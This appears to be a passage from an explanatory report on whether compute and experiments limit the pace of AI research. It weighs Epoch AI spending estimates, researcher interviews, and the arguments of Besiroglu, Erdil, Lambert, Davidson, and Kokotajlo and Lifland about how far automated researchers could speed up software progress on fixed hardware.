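# Do experiments and compute limit the speed of AI research, and how fast could automated research go?

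## How AI research is done and what it consumes

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs, called models, acquire their abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improve their models partly by buying more computing power ("compute") and partly by finding better ways to use it, mostly through experiments. A researcher changes something about how a model learns, trains a model with the change and measures whether it is better. Each experiment occupies expensive, specialised chips that the company also wants for other purposes.

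AI systems now do a growing share of AI researchers' work. A company that automated all of it could have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, but with the same number of chips. Some people expect AI progress to then become many times faster. Others expect a much smaller gain, because new ideas would have to wait for chips to test them.

### One idea, from proposal to adoption

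Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design with two repeating parts, one of which is the feed-forward layer. A researcher might read earlier results, suspect that this layer uses its capacity badly and sketch a replacement. This step takes almost no compute, but it does take research labour, meaning the thinking and coding that go into research, whether a person or an AI does them. Writing the code is also labour, though humans no longer do most of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's own count: AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

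The researcher then uses chips to train two small models on the same text with the same amount of compute, one with the new layer and one, the baseline, without it. The researcher usually compares their losses. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. For a fair comparison, both models need tuning, because the new layer may work best with a different learning rate (the size of each correction during training) and almost any idea looks good against a badly tuned baseline. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point also end at slightly different losses, so a tiny gain may be due to chance, and the researcher has to repeat the pair a few times to check.

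If the gain survives, the researcher tries it on larger models, since some improvements fade as models grow and others get stronger. Costs climb steeply along the way. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, convert the size of a run into money like this:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

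A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a model at six times its parameters (adjustable numbers) times the tokens (word fragments) it trains on. These estimates assume a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a utilisation of 25% (the fraction of peak speed it achieves) and a price of $2 an hour. A test model with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens, needs 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which take one chip 80 minutes and cost under $3. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as many tokens, needs 10,000 times as many operations, which take about 13,000 chip-hours and cost about $27,000. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the low end of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, would take about 11 million chip-hours and cost about $22 million.

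Before spending that much money, the company combines the new layer with other candidate changes and trains intermediate models, in what researchers often call "derisking runs", to check that everything still works together. The layer then enters the final training run, which produces the model the company releases. Such a run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

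For most of those months the person who proposed the layer can only wait. More staff would not shorten the run, and more chips would shorten it only up to a point, because each update to the model starts from the result of the one before. Researchers also have shorter waits throughout the cycle, while a test sits in the queue for chips or trains overnight, and they fill the gaps by keeping several projects going. Chips also sit idle until researchers are ready to use them. Denain and Wu note that experiments use hardware less efficiently than final runs do, because of pauses between runs, failed jobs and debugging. Quicker researchers could presumably recover some of that idle time without new hardware, although Denain and Wu give no figure for it.

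### Why researchers have to run the experiment

Researchers need these experiments because theory can rarely predict which changes will help. Training a large model involves billions of small numerical corrections, and no one has a theory that can predict how a proposed layer will affect the loss after training. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that people need chips to learn which of their ideas are good, and that the chips have nothing useful to run without people.

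In one real case from 2020, Noam Shazeer, then at Google, tried several versions of the feed-forward layer in which one part of the signal acts as a gate on another. They lowered the loss, but Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 both use one of those versions.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, apparently doesn't work for the reason its inventors gave. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015 and credited its success to steadier inputs for each layer. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT deliberately made the inputs unsteady again, and the method still helped. By then image-recognition researchers had been using it widely for years.

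Even the field's best quantitative rules come from measurement. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many small models and fitted curves, called scaling laws, that predict loss from model size, data and compute. Developers used them to decide how large a model to build. Two years later a DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, found that the recommended models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and demonstrated a better balance with a model called Chinchilla. This correction, one of the most valuable changes of the period, came from more and better experiments.

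Although AI research is empirical, a good scaling law lets a company forecast the results of an expensive training run from cheaper ones. *Turning compute into intelligence*, an article in the investor's newsletter Air Street Press, describes the work of Anthropic's Science of Scaling team as reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute. Ted Moskovitz, who leads the team, says in the article that AI systems are complex but understandable. But the forecasts rely on earlier runs, and a new method may not follow the curve fitted to them.

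### Four uses for the same chips

An AI company uses its chips for four kinds of work. It runs experiments to test ideas, using compute called experiment compute, and carries out final training runs. It also serves users, which takes computation for every chatbot answer; engineers call this inference. Finally, it now runs AI systems that do research, including any automated researcher, an AI that does a human researcher's work without step-by-step direction. Chips running an automated researcher are not available at the same time for that researcher's experiments.

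The best-known public breakdown of compute spending is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. It starts from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. The reports also gave a $1 billion charge for research compute, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which puts the full cost of 2024's research compute at $2 billion. Because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates "training" from "research", Epoch combined the two into $5 billion for research and development (R&D). It estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced up to early 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost roughly $500 million.

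That leaves about $4.5 billion, two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending, that went neither to serving customers nor to training the final version of any released model. Some of it paid for generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never released, rather than for experiments in the narrow sense. The spending totals are also uncertain because they come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. They leave out whatever Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

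Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual by applying the method to two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For Anthropic, Epoch AI used press reports of the company's 2025 finances.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Final runs as share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
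| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | no estimate |
| MiniMax, Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | no estimate | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | no estimate | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it drops to about 12% without that model family. Denain and Wu also consider whether a company behind the frontier can copy what the leaders' experiments have already shown and skip much of the testing. Z.ai does not fit that explanation, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

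Newer figures show OpenAI's compute for serving users catching up with its compute for R&D. Epoch AI reports that R&D compute spending grew to a projected $9 billion in 2025 but that inference spending grew faster, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split at roughly half and half. Anthropic still uses most of its compute for R&D. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, less than a third of it for serving customers.

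The compute needed to run AI systems as researchers hardly mattered in 2024, and data on it has only recently appeared. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes compute allocation among three measures that the company has begun to publish. AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). EconoTimes doesn't separate the compute used to run the AI systems from the compute used by the experiments they launch, so the 12% figure is an uncertain guide to how much the systems themselves use.

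*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 innovations in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. OpenAI's total computing capacity grew faster, quadrupling in both 2024 and 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate.

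### Software progress and effective compute

Experiments produce software progress, which is improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and code, with the hardware unchanged. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of ability. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency.

Suppose a company needs 10²⁵ operations this year to train a model that passes a certain test. Next year, cleaner data and a better architecture let it train a model that does as well with a quarter as many operations, so its software is four times as efficient. If the company also triples the size of its training run, to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, its effective compute is 3 × 4 = 12 times what it was. If it kept the same chips and the same size of run, its effective compute would still be four times as large. The dispute over automated research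 is mainly about how much it could increase this yearly gain in software efficiency.

Nobody knows precisely how fast training is becoming more compute-efficient. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter found estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times a year for the initial stage of training. Its author's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Public data are limited, and careless comparisons give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly, that would be a gain of more than 200 million times a year.

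The concept also has weaknesses. Better data may account for most of the gain, so "software progress" is a safer name than the common "algorithmic progress". Distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, makes it possible to reach an existing level of ability with much less compute, but it doesn't produce a new level, because somebody has to train the large model first. The gain from an idea can also depend on the size of the run. In Hans Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale tests, which Epoch AI discusses, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company can therefore record software progress without a new idea, simply by training larger models, but that part of the gain would disappear if its hardware were held fixed.

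### What "bottleneck" can mean

People who agree that compute is a bottleneck may still disagree about almost everything that follows, because the word covers at least three situations.

The part of a job that cannot be sped up sets a hard ceiling on how fast the whole job can go. The discussion around an analysis by Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives an example from programming. If half of a job is coding and the other half cannot go any faster, even instant, free coding at most doubles the output. Speeding up a fraction p of the work by a factor s makes the whole 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times as fast. With p at one half, coding ten times faster makes the whole job about 1.8 times as fast, and coding infinitely fast makes it twice as fast. If experiments worked like the half that cannot go faster, a million extra researchers would soon reach the same ceiling.

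Limited compute could instead hold research back more and more as the workforce grows. If progress on a fixed stock of chips rises with the square root of research labour, a hundred times the labour brings ten times the progress, and ten thousand times the labour brings a hundred times the progress. Adding labour always brings more progress, but by a smaller and smaller proportion of the labour added. The slowdown could be mild or severe depending on the exponent, which is one half in this example.

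Alternatively, compute may just be expensive. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Companies can also move chips from one use to another. With its 2025 compute split evenly between R&D and products, OpenAI could have roughly doubled its R&D compute by shutting down every product, but only once, and it would have lost the revenue that pays for the chips. A company can buy more compute over several years, but its supply is close to fixed over a few weeks, so a very fast acceleration would have to happen on roughly the chips already in place. Whether that supply would stop the acceleration or only slow it depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution, and on how close to full size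 an experiment must be to give a reliable answer.

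## The case that experiments and compute set the pace

Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Epoch AI, and Ege Erdil, who used to work there, are among the best-known defenders of the view that a shortage of chips would soon slow automated researchers. In April 2025 they argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that growth in computing power has driven much of AI's software progress, because more chips let researchers run more and larger experiments. Erdil added that someone working ten or fifteen years earlier probably couldn't have conceived of today's important methods, which came from abundant compute and what people learned by using it.

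### From unpredictable results to a shortage of chips

Researchers can rarely tell in advance which ideas will work, so they collect ideas faster than they can test them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay from early 2025, quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, as saying that people have long lists of things to try and that a change which helps a small model can hurt a large one. Researchers have to guess from trend lines which ideas to test at larger scale, and only the larger test shows whether an idea works there. Douglas thought that with ten times as much compute, DeepMind's Gemini programme might go about five times faster.

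More researchers would not help much if a company's chips are already busy. Inference Magazine makes this argument from the viewpoint of an AI company's chief scientist. A researcher costs between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year, while the chips for experiments cost billions, so a chief scientist with idle chips would hire researchers if ideas were lacking, or engineers if researchers had no time to code their ideas. A well-run company should therefore keep its chips fully used, so a new researcher can get compute only by taking it from someone else. If that person is one of the company's best scientists, the new hire could even slow the company down.

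This is a good reason to expect chips to be busy, but they may still be running mediocre experiments. The chief scientist also stops hiring when another human researcher would add less value than they cost, so we can't infer from those hiring decisions how much a company would gain from researchers who cost almost nothing.

The shortage should get worse as research goes on. Besiroglu described two opposing effects that economists find in research. Past discoveries make later researchers more productive, but people also make the easy discoveries first. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the balance between these effects for several kinds of software. If thinking were the only input, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace on fixed hardware, would be about as likely as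 not. If progress also takes experiments, each further gain needs more or bigger ones. Barnett's estimate that the compute behind significant innovations doubled every year is consistent with this. So far companies have bought chips fast enough to keep up, but an explosion on fixed hardware would have no new chips to draw on.

Besiroglu and Erdil support the argument mostly with historical patterns. Traditional software has improved by about 30% a year, roughly the same rate as chips. AI software began to improve faster when deep learning arrived, which is also when compute began to grow faster. Important innovations tend to come from companies with many chips rather than from universities. Several made better use of hardware, including the transformer, which lets many chips work in parallel.

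These patterns are at best weak evidence that compute sets the pace. Epoch AI estimated both the growth of experiment compute and the rate of software progress at three to four times a year, but estimates of software progress vary so widely that the match could be a coincidence. Researchers may also explain part of the pattern, since companies hired many more of them over the same years and those with the most chips can usually attract the best people.

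Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind despite having much less compute. Erdil replied that if two inputs complement each other, a shortage of either can hold a company back, so a badly run laboratory can waste many chips. The view therefore applies to a company that already uses its chips well and then multiplies only its research labour.

How far such a company would get depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it used one from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. At that value, a software intelligence explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. But factories are only loosely comparable to AI laboratories, and Epoch AI concedes that the evidence is low-quality and that the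 true value for AI research could be 1 or higher.

### Whether an automated researcher is worth its chips

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. Inference Magazine's very rough guess is that an AI company uses 60% of its compute to serve customers, 30% to train its next model and 10% for experiments. The company needs its revenue and its next model, so the chips for automated researchers would have to come out of the 10% for experiments. But the best human researchers already have more ideas than they can test. If the AI's ideas are no better than theirs, the company gains nothing by giving up experiments to get more ideas, and the magazine concludes that the company should "run zero copies" of the AI.

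On this reasoning, a company would never use an AI whose ideas were 90% as good as its best people's, but would start using one whose ideas were sometimes 105% as good. The magazine expects companies to struggle to tell when an AI has passed that point, and to be wary of switching too early in case a competitor's human researchers have better ideas.

The argument is weaker if a company has more room in its budget, and Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests far more room than the magazine's 10%. The argument also depends on what the copies do. If Douglas's guess holds for small changes, a company that moved 1% of its experiment chips to automated researchers would slow down by about 0.7%. The copies would be worth running if they made the remaining experiments slightly more than 0.7% more productive, perhaps by catching bugs or stopping hopeless runs early, neither of which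 requires brilliant ideas. Anthropic evidently thinks some copies are worth running, since it already uses part of its R&D compute for AI-driven research.

### Lambert's brakes

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that AI research will suddenly accelerate, but his reasons have less to do with the number of chips. His *State of play of AI progress* (2025) responds to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI research becomes hundreds of times as productive within a few years.

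Lambert thinks research could speed up that much only if it consisted entirely of writing efficient code and pushing the loss down. But much of it is messier, such as looking through data, building intuitions and launching expensive runs on a hunch. AI systems are good at improving a score by trial and error, but Lambert doubts that this would have led anyone to try training GPT-3.

Lambert thinks data also limits the speed of research, because most improvements come from it and AI will struggle with it. While developing a set of models called Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the models' mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that no one could have reached by steadily improving a score.

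Lambert also expects progress to get harder as AI products become more complicated. ChatGPT now combines a model with search, code execution and memory, so improving any one part changes the whole product less. Each round of scaling also costs more. Lambert doubts that companies short of compute would give billions of dollars' worth to automated researchers when they could spend it on fairly well-understood improvements to the next model.

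Lambert proposed checking the forecast by watching how companies divide compute between research and serving customers. If putting more compute into research could bring very rapid progress, companies would make serving customers a much lower priority, so a falling share for research would suggest that it can't. The evidence so far is mixed, since R&D's share fell at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025 but seems to have risen at Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

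Lambert has since become more impressed by what AI can do for research, but still doesn't expect an explosion. In March, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement was real, and expected at least a year of rapid progress but no fast takeoff. In October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agreed that models would surpass humans within a few years at engineering for large groups of chips. Lambert thinks this would make experiments much easier to carry out, but wouldn't make the resulting models dramatically different in nature. Lambert expects good ideas to become more valuable as execution gets easier, whereas according to Inference Magazine, companies already have more ideas than they can test.

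### What AI researchers expected

In March 2024, the research organisation Forethought interviewed five researchers who had worked at leading AI companies for its paper *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Forethought asked them how much faster their company could progress if 30 AI copies replaced each employee. Each copy would have that employee's skills but think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on separate chips.

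The interviewers first asked each researcher to pick a large project from their past and say how long it would have taken in this scenario. They then asked how quickly the company would make progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years, although some interviewees answered for other periods.

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments. One said their field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so a large increase in labour would not produce an enormous speed-up. Overall, Forethought reports that AI progress might go between 2 and 20 times as fast, though the researchers stressed their uncertainty. The table converts their answers into multiples of the normal speed, with the amount of normal progress in brackets. The last three columns are estimates for single improvements, and most of these cover only the experimental part of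 a project.

| Researcher | Progress, shorter period | Progress, longer period | No bugs in experiments | Smaller experiments wherever possible | Better allocation of people and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× (3 years) | 3× (30 years) | 1.3× | 1.05× | 1.2× |
| 2 | 3.3× (5 years) | no estimate | 1.5–2× | more than from removing bugs | about as much as from removing bugs |
| 3 | no estimate | 20× (60 years) | 2–5× | 10× | 10–100× |
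| 4 | 10× (3 years) | 2.5–3.3× (10 years) | 2–5× | very large | very little |
| 5 | 3× (3 years) | 5–10× (10 years) | 1.05× | 1.15–1.2× | 1.05× |

The researchers disagreed about almost every way around the shortage. Researcher 3 thought better allocation of people and chips could make a whole project 10 to 100 times faster, while Researcher 5 expected a 5% speedup. Some of the gap comes from different views of how efficient companies already are. One interviewee said companies had already optimised their use of chips, especially for large experiments. Another thought companies lose a great deal to poor communication and to teams doing work of doubtful value, problems a company of AIs might avoid.

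They also disagreed about whether the acceleration would last. Researcher 4 expected progress to be ten times as fast at first but only about three times as fast over a longer period, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow. One interviewee thought companies would use up the easy improvements and then see diminishing returns unless they got more compute. Another expected a new paradigm comparable to the transformer within three to ten years, and thought abundant labour would help companies find it sooner.

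Even the highest estimate is a small gain from 900 times the labour, since progress would be 30 times as fast if it rose with the square root of research labour. But a twentyfold speed-up would fit 60 years of progress into three, so a researcher can consider compute the main bottleneck and still expect an enormous acceleration. Giving the copies their own chips favoured faster progress, but the scenario also assumed that they would never become smarter than the people they replaced. Forethought found the five researchers through its authors' professional networks and considers them most representative of people who expect fairly quick progress.

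Epoch AI published a related set of interviews, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), in August 2024. Owen spoke for an hour each with eight researchers and engineers, four of whom had helped to develop large language models at leading companies or in open-source projects. He asked which parts of their work AI could take over within five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20–50% extremely optimistic. The other four fell in between. The optimists were closer to the truth, at least on coding, since AI was writing most of Anthropic's code less than two years later.

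Six of the eight said planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that these took far less time than engineering and debugging. AI that takes over the engineering can therefore save researchers a lot of time without improving the decisions a project most depends on. One of the sceptics also thought researchers need to write new experiments themselves, because they keep track of the choices they make and need that knowledge when something goes wrong.

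Three participants suggested that if running the AI systems took a lot of compute, companies might prefer to use spare chips for experiments and larger models. This is close to Inference Magazine's argument, and it came from people who do AI research themselves. But Owen asked about automating researchers' tasks, not about how much faster AI would improve, and said the link between the two was unclear, so the study is only indirect evidence about the pace of progress.

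### Erdil's forecast and how the view could be wrong

Erdil has never presented the case as settled. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argued that real-world data would also run short and that a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks, but admitted that these arguments "are not very strong". Erdil put the chance at about 10% that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress will become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubles.

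Erdil also considered a much broader explosion quite plausible. If AI had automated much of the economy, the economy could build chips and collect data much faster, so research would no longer be limited to existing chips and data. The shortage would then delay very rapid AI progress without making it impossible. At the time, Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years.

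By November 2026 Erdil was working at Google DeepMind and had moved somewhat closer to the other side. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) presents a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, and said the main difference between them was whether they believed in a software intelligence explosion. His median date for full automation was 2040.

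Erdil now gives a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about three years, which is a large concession for a leading sceptic. That probability is at least as high as the one the earlier article gave to an acceleration over a decade. The 2025 and 2026 forecasts don't describe exactly the same events, so we can't measure precisely how far Erdil moved.

The clearest evidence against the view would come from a company that multiplied its research labour, kept its chips fixed and still made much faster progress. Nobody has published such a test. Besiroglu said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some companies have several teams doing the initial training of models, with different numbers of people and chips, and called on the companies to release the results. Those results would not settle the question, because companies rarely let labour and chips get far out of balance, and millions of automated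 researchers would put the two extremely out of balance. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

Researchers' intuitions are weak evidence of how much compute matters. In a survey Patel described, AI researchers told Kokotajlo that with a thirtieth of their compute, they would expect to make about a third of their usual progress. If Douglas's guess about increases in compute also applied to cuts, they would make only about 9%. Erdil suggested that the survey might be too optimistic because one researcher with few chips can still learn from others who have more, but an entire industry with a thirtieth of its compute could not.

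Inference Magazine names two developments that would undermine its argument. One is an AI that predicts the results of experiments much better than the best humans, because the company could then skip the failures and make more progress with the same chips. The other is a large fall in the compute needed to run automated researchers. If a company could run the same number of them on half the compute, it could give the other half to experiments.

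The case also relies on a historical observation that now needs rechecking. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that people had been automating research programming for decades, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, without any dramatic acceleration. But at the time, AI did not yet write most of the code at the leading companies. If their software has since improved much faster than their experiment compute has grown, that would be strong evidence against the view that experiments set the pace.

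## The case that automated researchers could go much faster on the same chips

Most people who expect automated researchers to greatly speed up AI progress agree that these researchers would run short of chips, but disagree with Besiroglu and Erdil about how soon the shortage would matter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives his best guess that limited compute would probably not block an acceleration in its early stages, but could well do so once software had improved by a few factors of ten. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. A smaller acceleration would be more likely.

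The basic idea is that smarter researchers can use compute more efficiently, as Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The size of the gain depends on how much compute companies now use on experiments that teach them little, or that they could have run with less compute.

### Getting more from each chip

Automated researchers could save compute by testing ideas on smaller models. Daniel Eth and Davidson point out in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A run a thousandth the size of a $22 million one costs about $22,000, so a company that could rely on small runs could try far more ideas. But OpenAI was predicting the results of a familiar training method, which doesn't show that small runs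 can reliably judge new methods.

Companies could also stop bad runs sooner. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the research behind the fast acceleration in *AI 2027*, says that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. If a run on 1,000 chips goes wrong and nobody notices for ten hours, the company wastes 10,000 chip-hours, or about $20,000 at $2 per chip-hour. An AI watching every run could stop this one within minutes, and could also end runs that had already given a clear answer. It would need good judgement, since some ideas look bad early in training and catch up later.

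Other failures can be prevented before the run starts. If some of the test questions have slipped into the training data, for example, the result is worthless and the team has to repeat the experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine AI coders searching for such mistakes before every experiment, however small. If bugs now ruin one run in five, removing them all would increase the number of useful results by 25%. Nobody has published the real share, and the researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed widely about the gain.

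Faster code lets the same chips run more experiments. In early 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released code that trained a small version of GPT-2 to a target loss in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. By January 2025 contributors to a related public project had cut this to 3 minutes, according to a forum post quoted in *Recursive self-improvement*, an article on an investor's blog. They combined many changes, including less precise arithmetic and a different way of updating the model. The same chips could then complete 15 times as many of these training runs in the same time.

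AI companies can't count on a similar gain, because their code probably has less room for improvement. Even the public project then stayed near 3 minutes for about six months. If chips run at 25% of their peak speed, as Denain and Wu assume, perfect code could make them do at most four times as much work, and any further gain has to come from methods that need fewer operations. Still, sceptics dispute the savings from better code least, since even Lambert expects models to surpass people at engineering for large groups of chips.

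Better experimental design gets more information out of each run. Suppose a team wants to test three changes and compare four runs with each change against four without it. Testing the changes one at a time takes 16 runs, four for the baseline and four for each change. Running each of the eight possible combinations once estimates each change's average effect just as precisely with half as many runs, because every change is present in four runs and absent from four. It also gives some indication of whether the changes interfere with each other. Statisticians have known this for about a century, but these experiments are more complicated to code and analyse, which would matter less if labour were abundant.

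Some improvements need no large training run. Programmers can give a finished model tools, such as a web browser or a program that splits a task among several copies of the model. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of such tools, better prompts and short rounds of extra training. The analysis found that in particular domains, a single innovation often helped as much as training the model with five times the compute, and occasionally a hundred times. Automated researchers could try thousands of these tools, but testing them on long tasks would also use a lot of compute, because the model has to do the tasks.

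### How much the savings add up to

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much each kind of saving would speed up software progress with two kinds of AI. A "superhuman coder" does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer, and the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 copies for every human researcher. A "superhuman AI researcher" is as fast and numerous but does the whole job of AI research as well as the best human.

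| Source of gain or loss | Superhuman coder | Further effect of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most valuable project | 1.5–3× | 1.5–3× |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2–2× | 1.5–3× |
| Less waste from bugs and late stopping | 1.2–2× | 1.5–3× |
| More informative experiments | 1.1–1.5× | 1.1–1.5× |
| Better research taste, from more thinking | not counted | 2–8× |
| Better research taste, from abler thinking | not counted | 1.5–5× |
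| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8–1× | 0.3–1× |
| All effects multiplied | 5.8× | 417×, including 5× from coding |
| Final forecast | 5× | 25× |

The largest gain from superhuman coders comes from using chips on better projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a company's best team has a fifth of the chips. Giving that team all the chips today might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote the next experiment. If the code took almost no time to write, the team could go about five times as fast.

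These forecasts already allow for a severe shortage of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume coding would become about 100 times as fast, but expect software progress to become only five times as fast because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and think about the results.

Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected their own figure of 417 as too high. The gains probably overlap, since a bug wastes less compute when the experiment is small or stopped early. Forethought's interviews show the same pattern. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the five researchers' estimated speed-ups from single improvements multiply to about 14 on average, but the researchers' direct estimates of the overall speed-up average about 5.

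The forecast of 25 comes from two other calculations, which gave 26 and 24. One starts from those interviews. The other assumes that thinking 30 times as fast is like having a thirtieth of the usual compute for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that people in that position would achieve 22% as much per hour of thought, which makes progress about seven times as fast before any allowance for extra copies or greater skill. They got 22% by adjusting and extrapolating the answers of six AI safety researchers to an informal poll. The close agreement between the two calculations is weaker support than it looks, because both use the same guess that a staff made up entirely of top researchers would be 2.5 times as productive. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the forecast relies heavily on intuition, and they published a revised model in December 2025.

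### Why one route might be enough

In a Forethought article, Davidson argues that there are several routes to better AI and only one has to work. He therefore thinks AI research doesn't fit the model economists often use, in which production is a chain and the scarcest input limits the output. Researchers might learn to extrapolate from small tests, design much better experiments, build better tools around models or use models to produce training data for later ones. Limited compute would prevent a software intelligence explosion only if it blocked all of these routes. Companies would move their effort to the route that made the best use of abundant labour.

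Davidson also uses this argument against the factory data that Epoch AI relied on. A company that makes washing machines can't make a small one and extrapolate, and it would gain much less from perfecting every step of its production than an AI company could. The data also show the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Davidson therefore thinks the data imply too low a limit on the speed of AI research.

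The economist Chad Jones has suggested that production may be more flexible in the long run because firms can invent methods that suit a larger workforce. A sudden influx of workers helps little at first because firms still use methods designed for fewer people. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could make this change in days or weeks instead of years. As an extreme case, he imagines unlimited AIs replacing an experiment entirely by doing the neural network's calculations in their heads. He doesn't propose this as a practical method, and it would save no computation because the AIs' thinking would use far more than the network does.

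The argument is persuasive about how companies would respond to a shortage, but a software intelligence explosion needs a route that keeps producing gains through many doublings of efficiency, or a series of routes that each open before the last one is exhausted. Tools can make a model much more useful for a while, but the model's own abilities may limit what the next tool adds. Each route also has steps that researchers can't skip. If they have to test a new source of training data in a large run, having three other routes doesn't shorten that run.

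Eth and Davidson concede much of this in their Forethought report. They think workarounds for a compute shortage could themselves slow progress. They also think historical rates may overstate how fast software would improve on fixed hardware, because each new generation of hardware made new discoveries possible. Without new hardware, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale.

### What if researchers were slower?

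Another way to judge the value of more labour is to imagine taking it away. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and his co-author Lifland compare three imaginary AI companies with the same total compute and ask how much each would improve its algorithms.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
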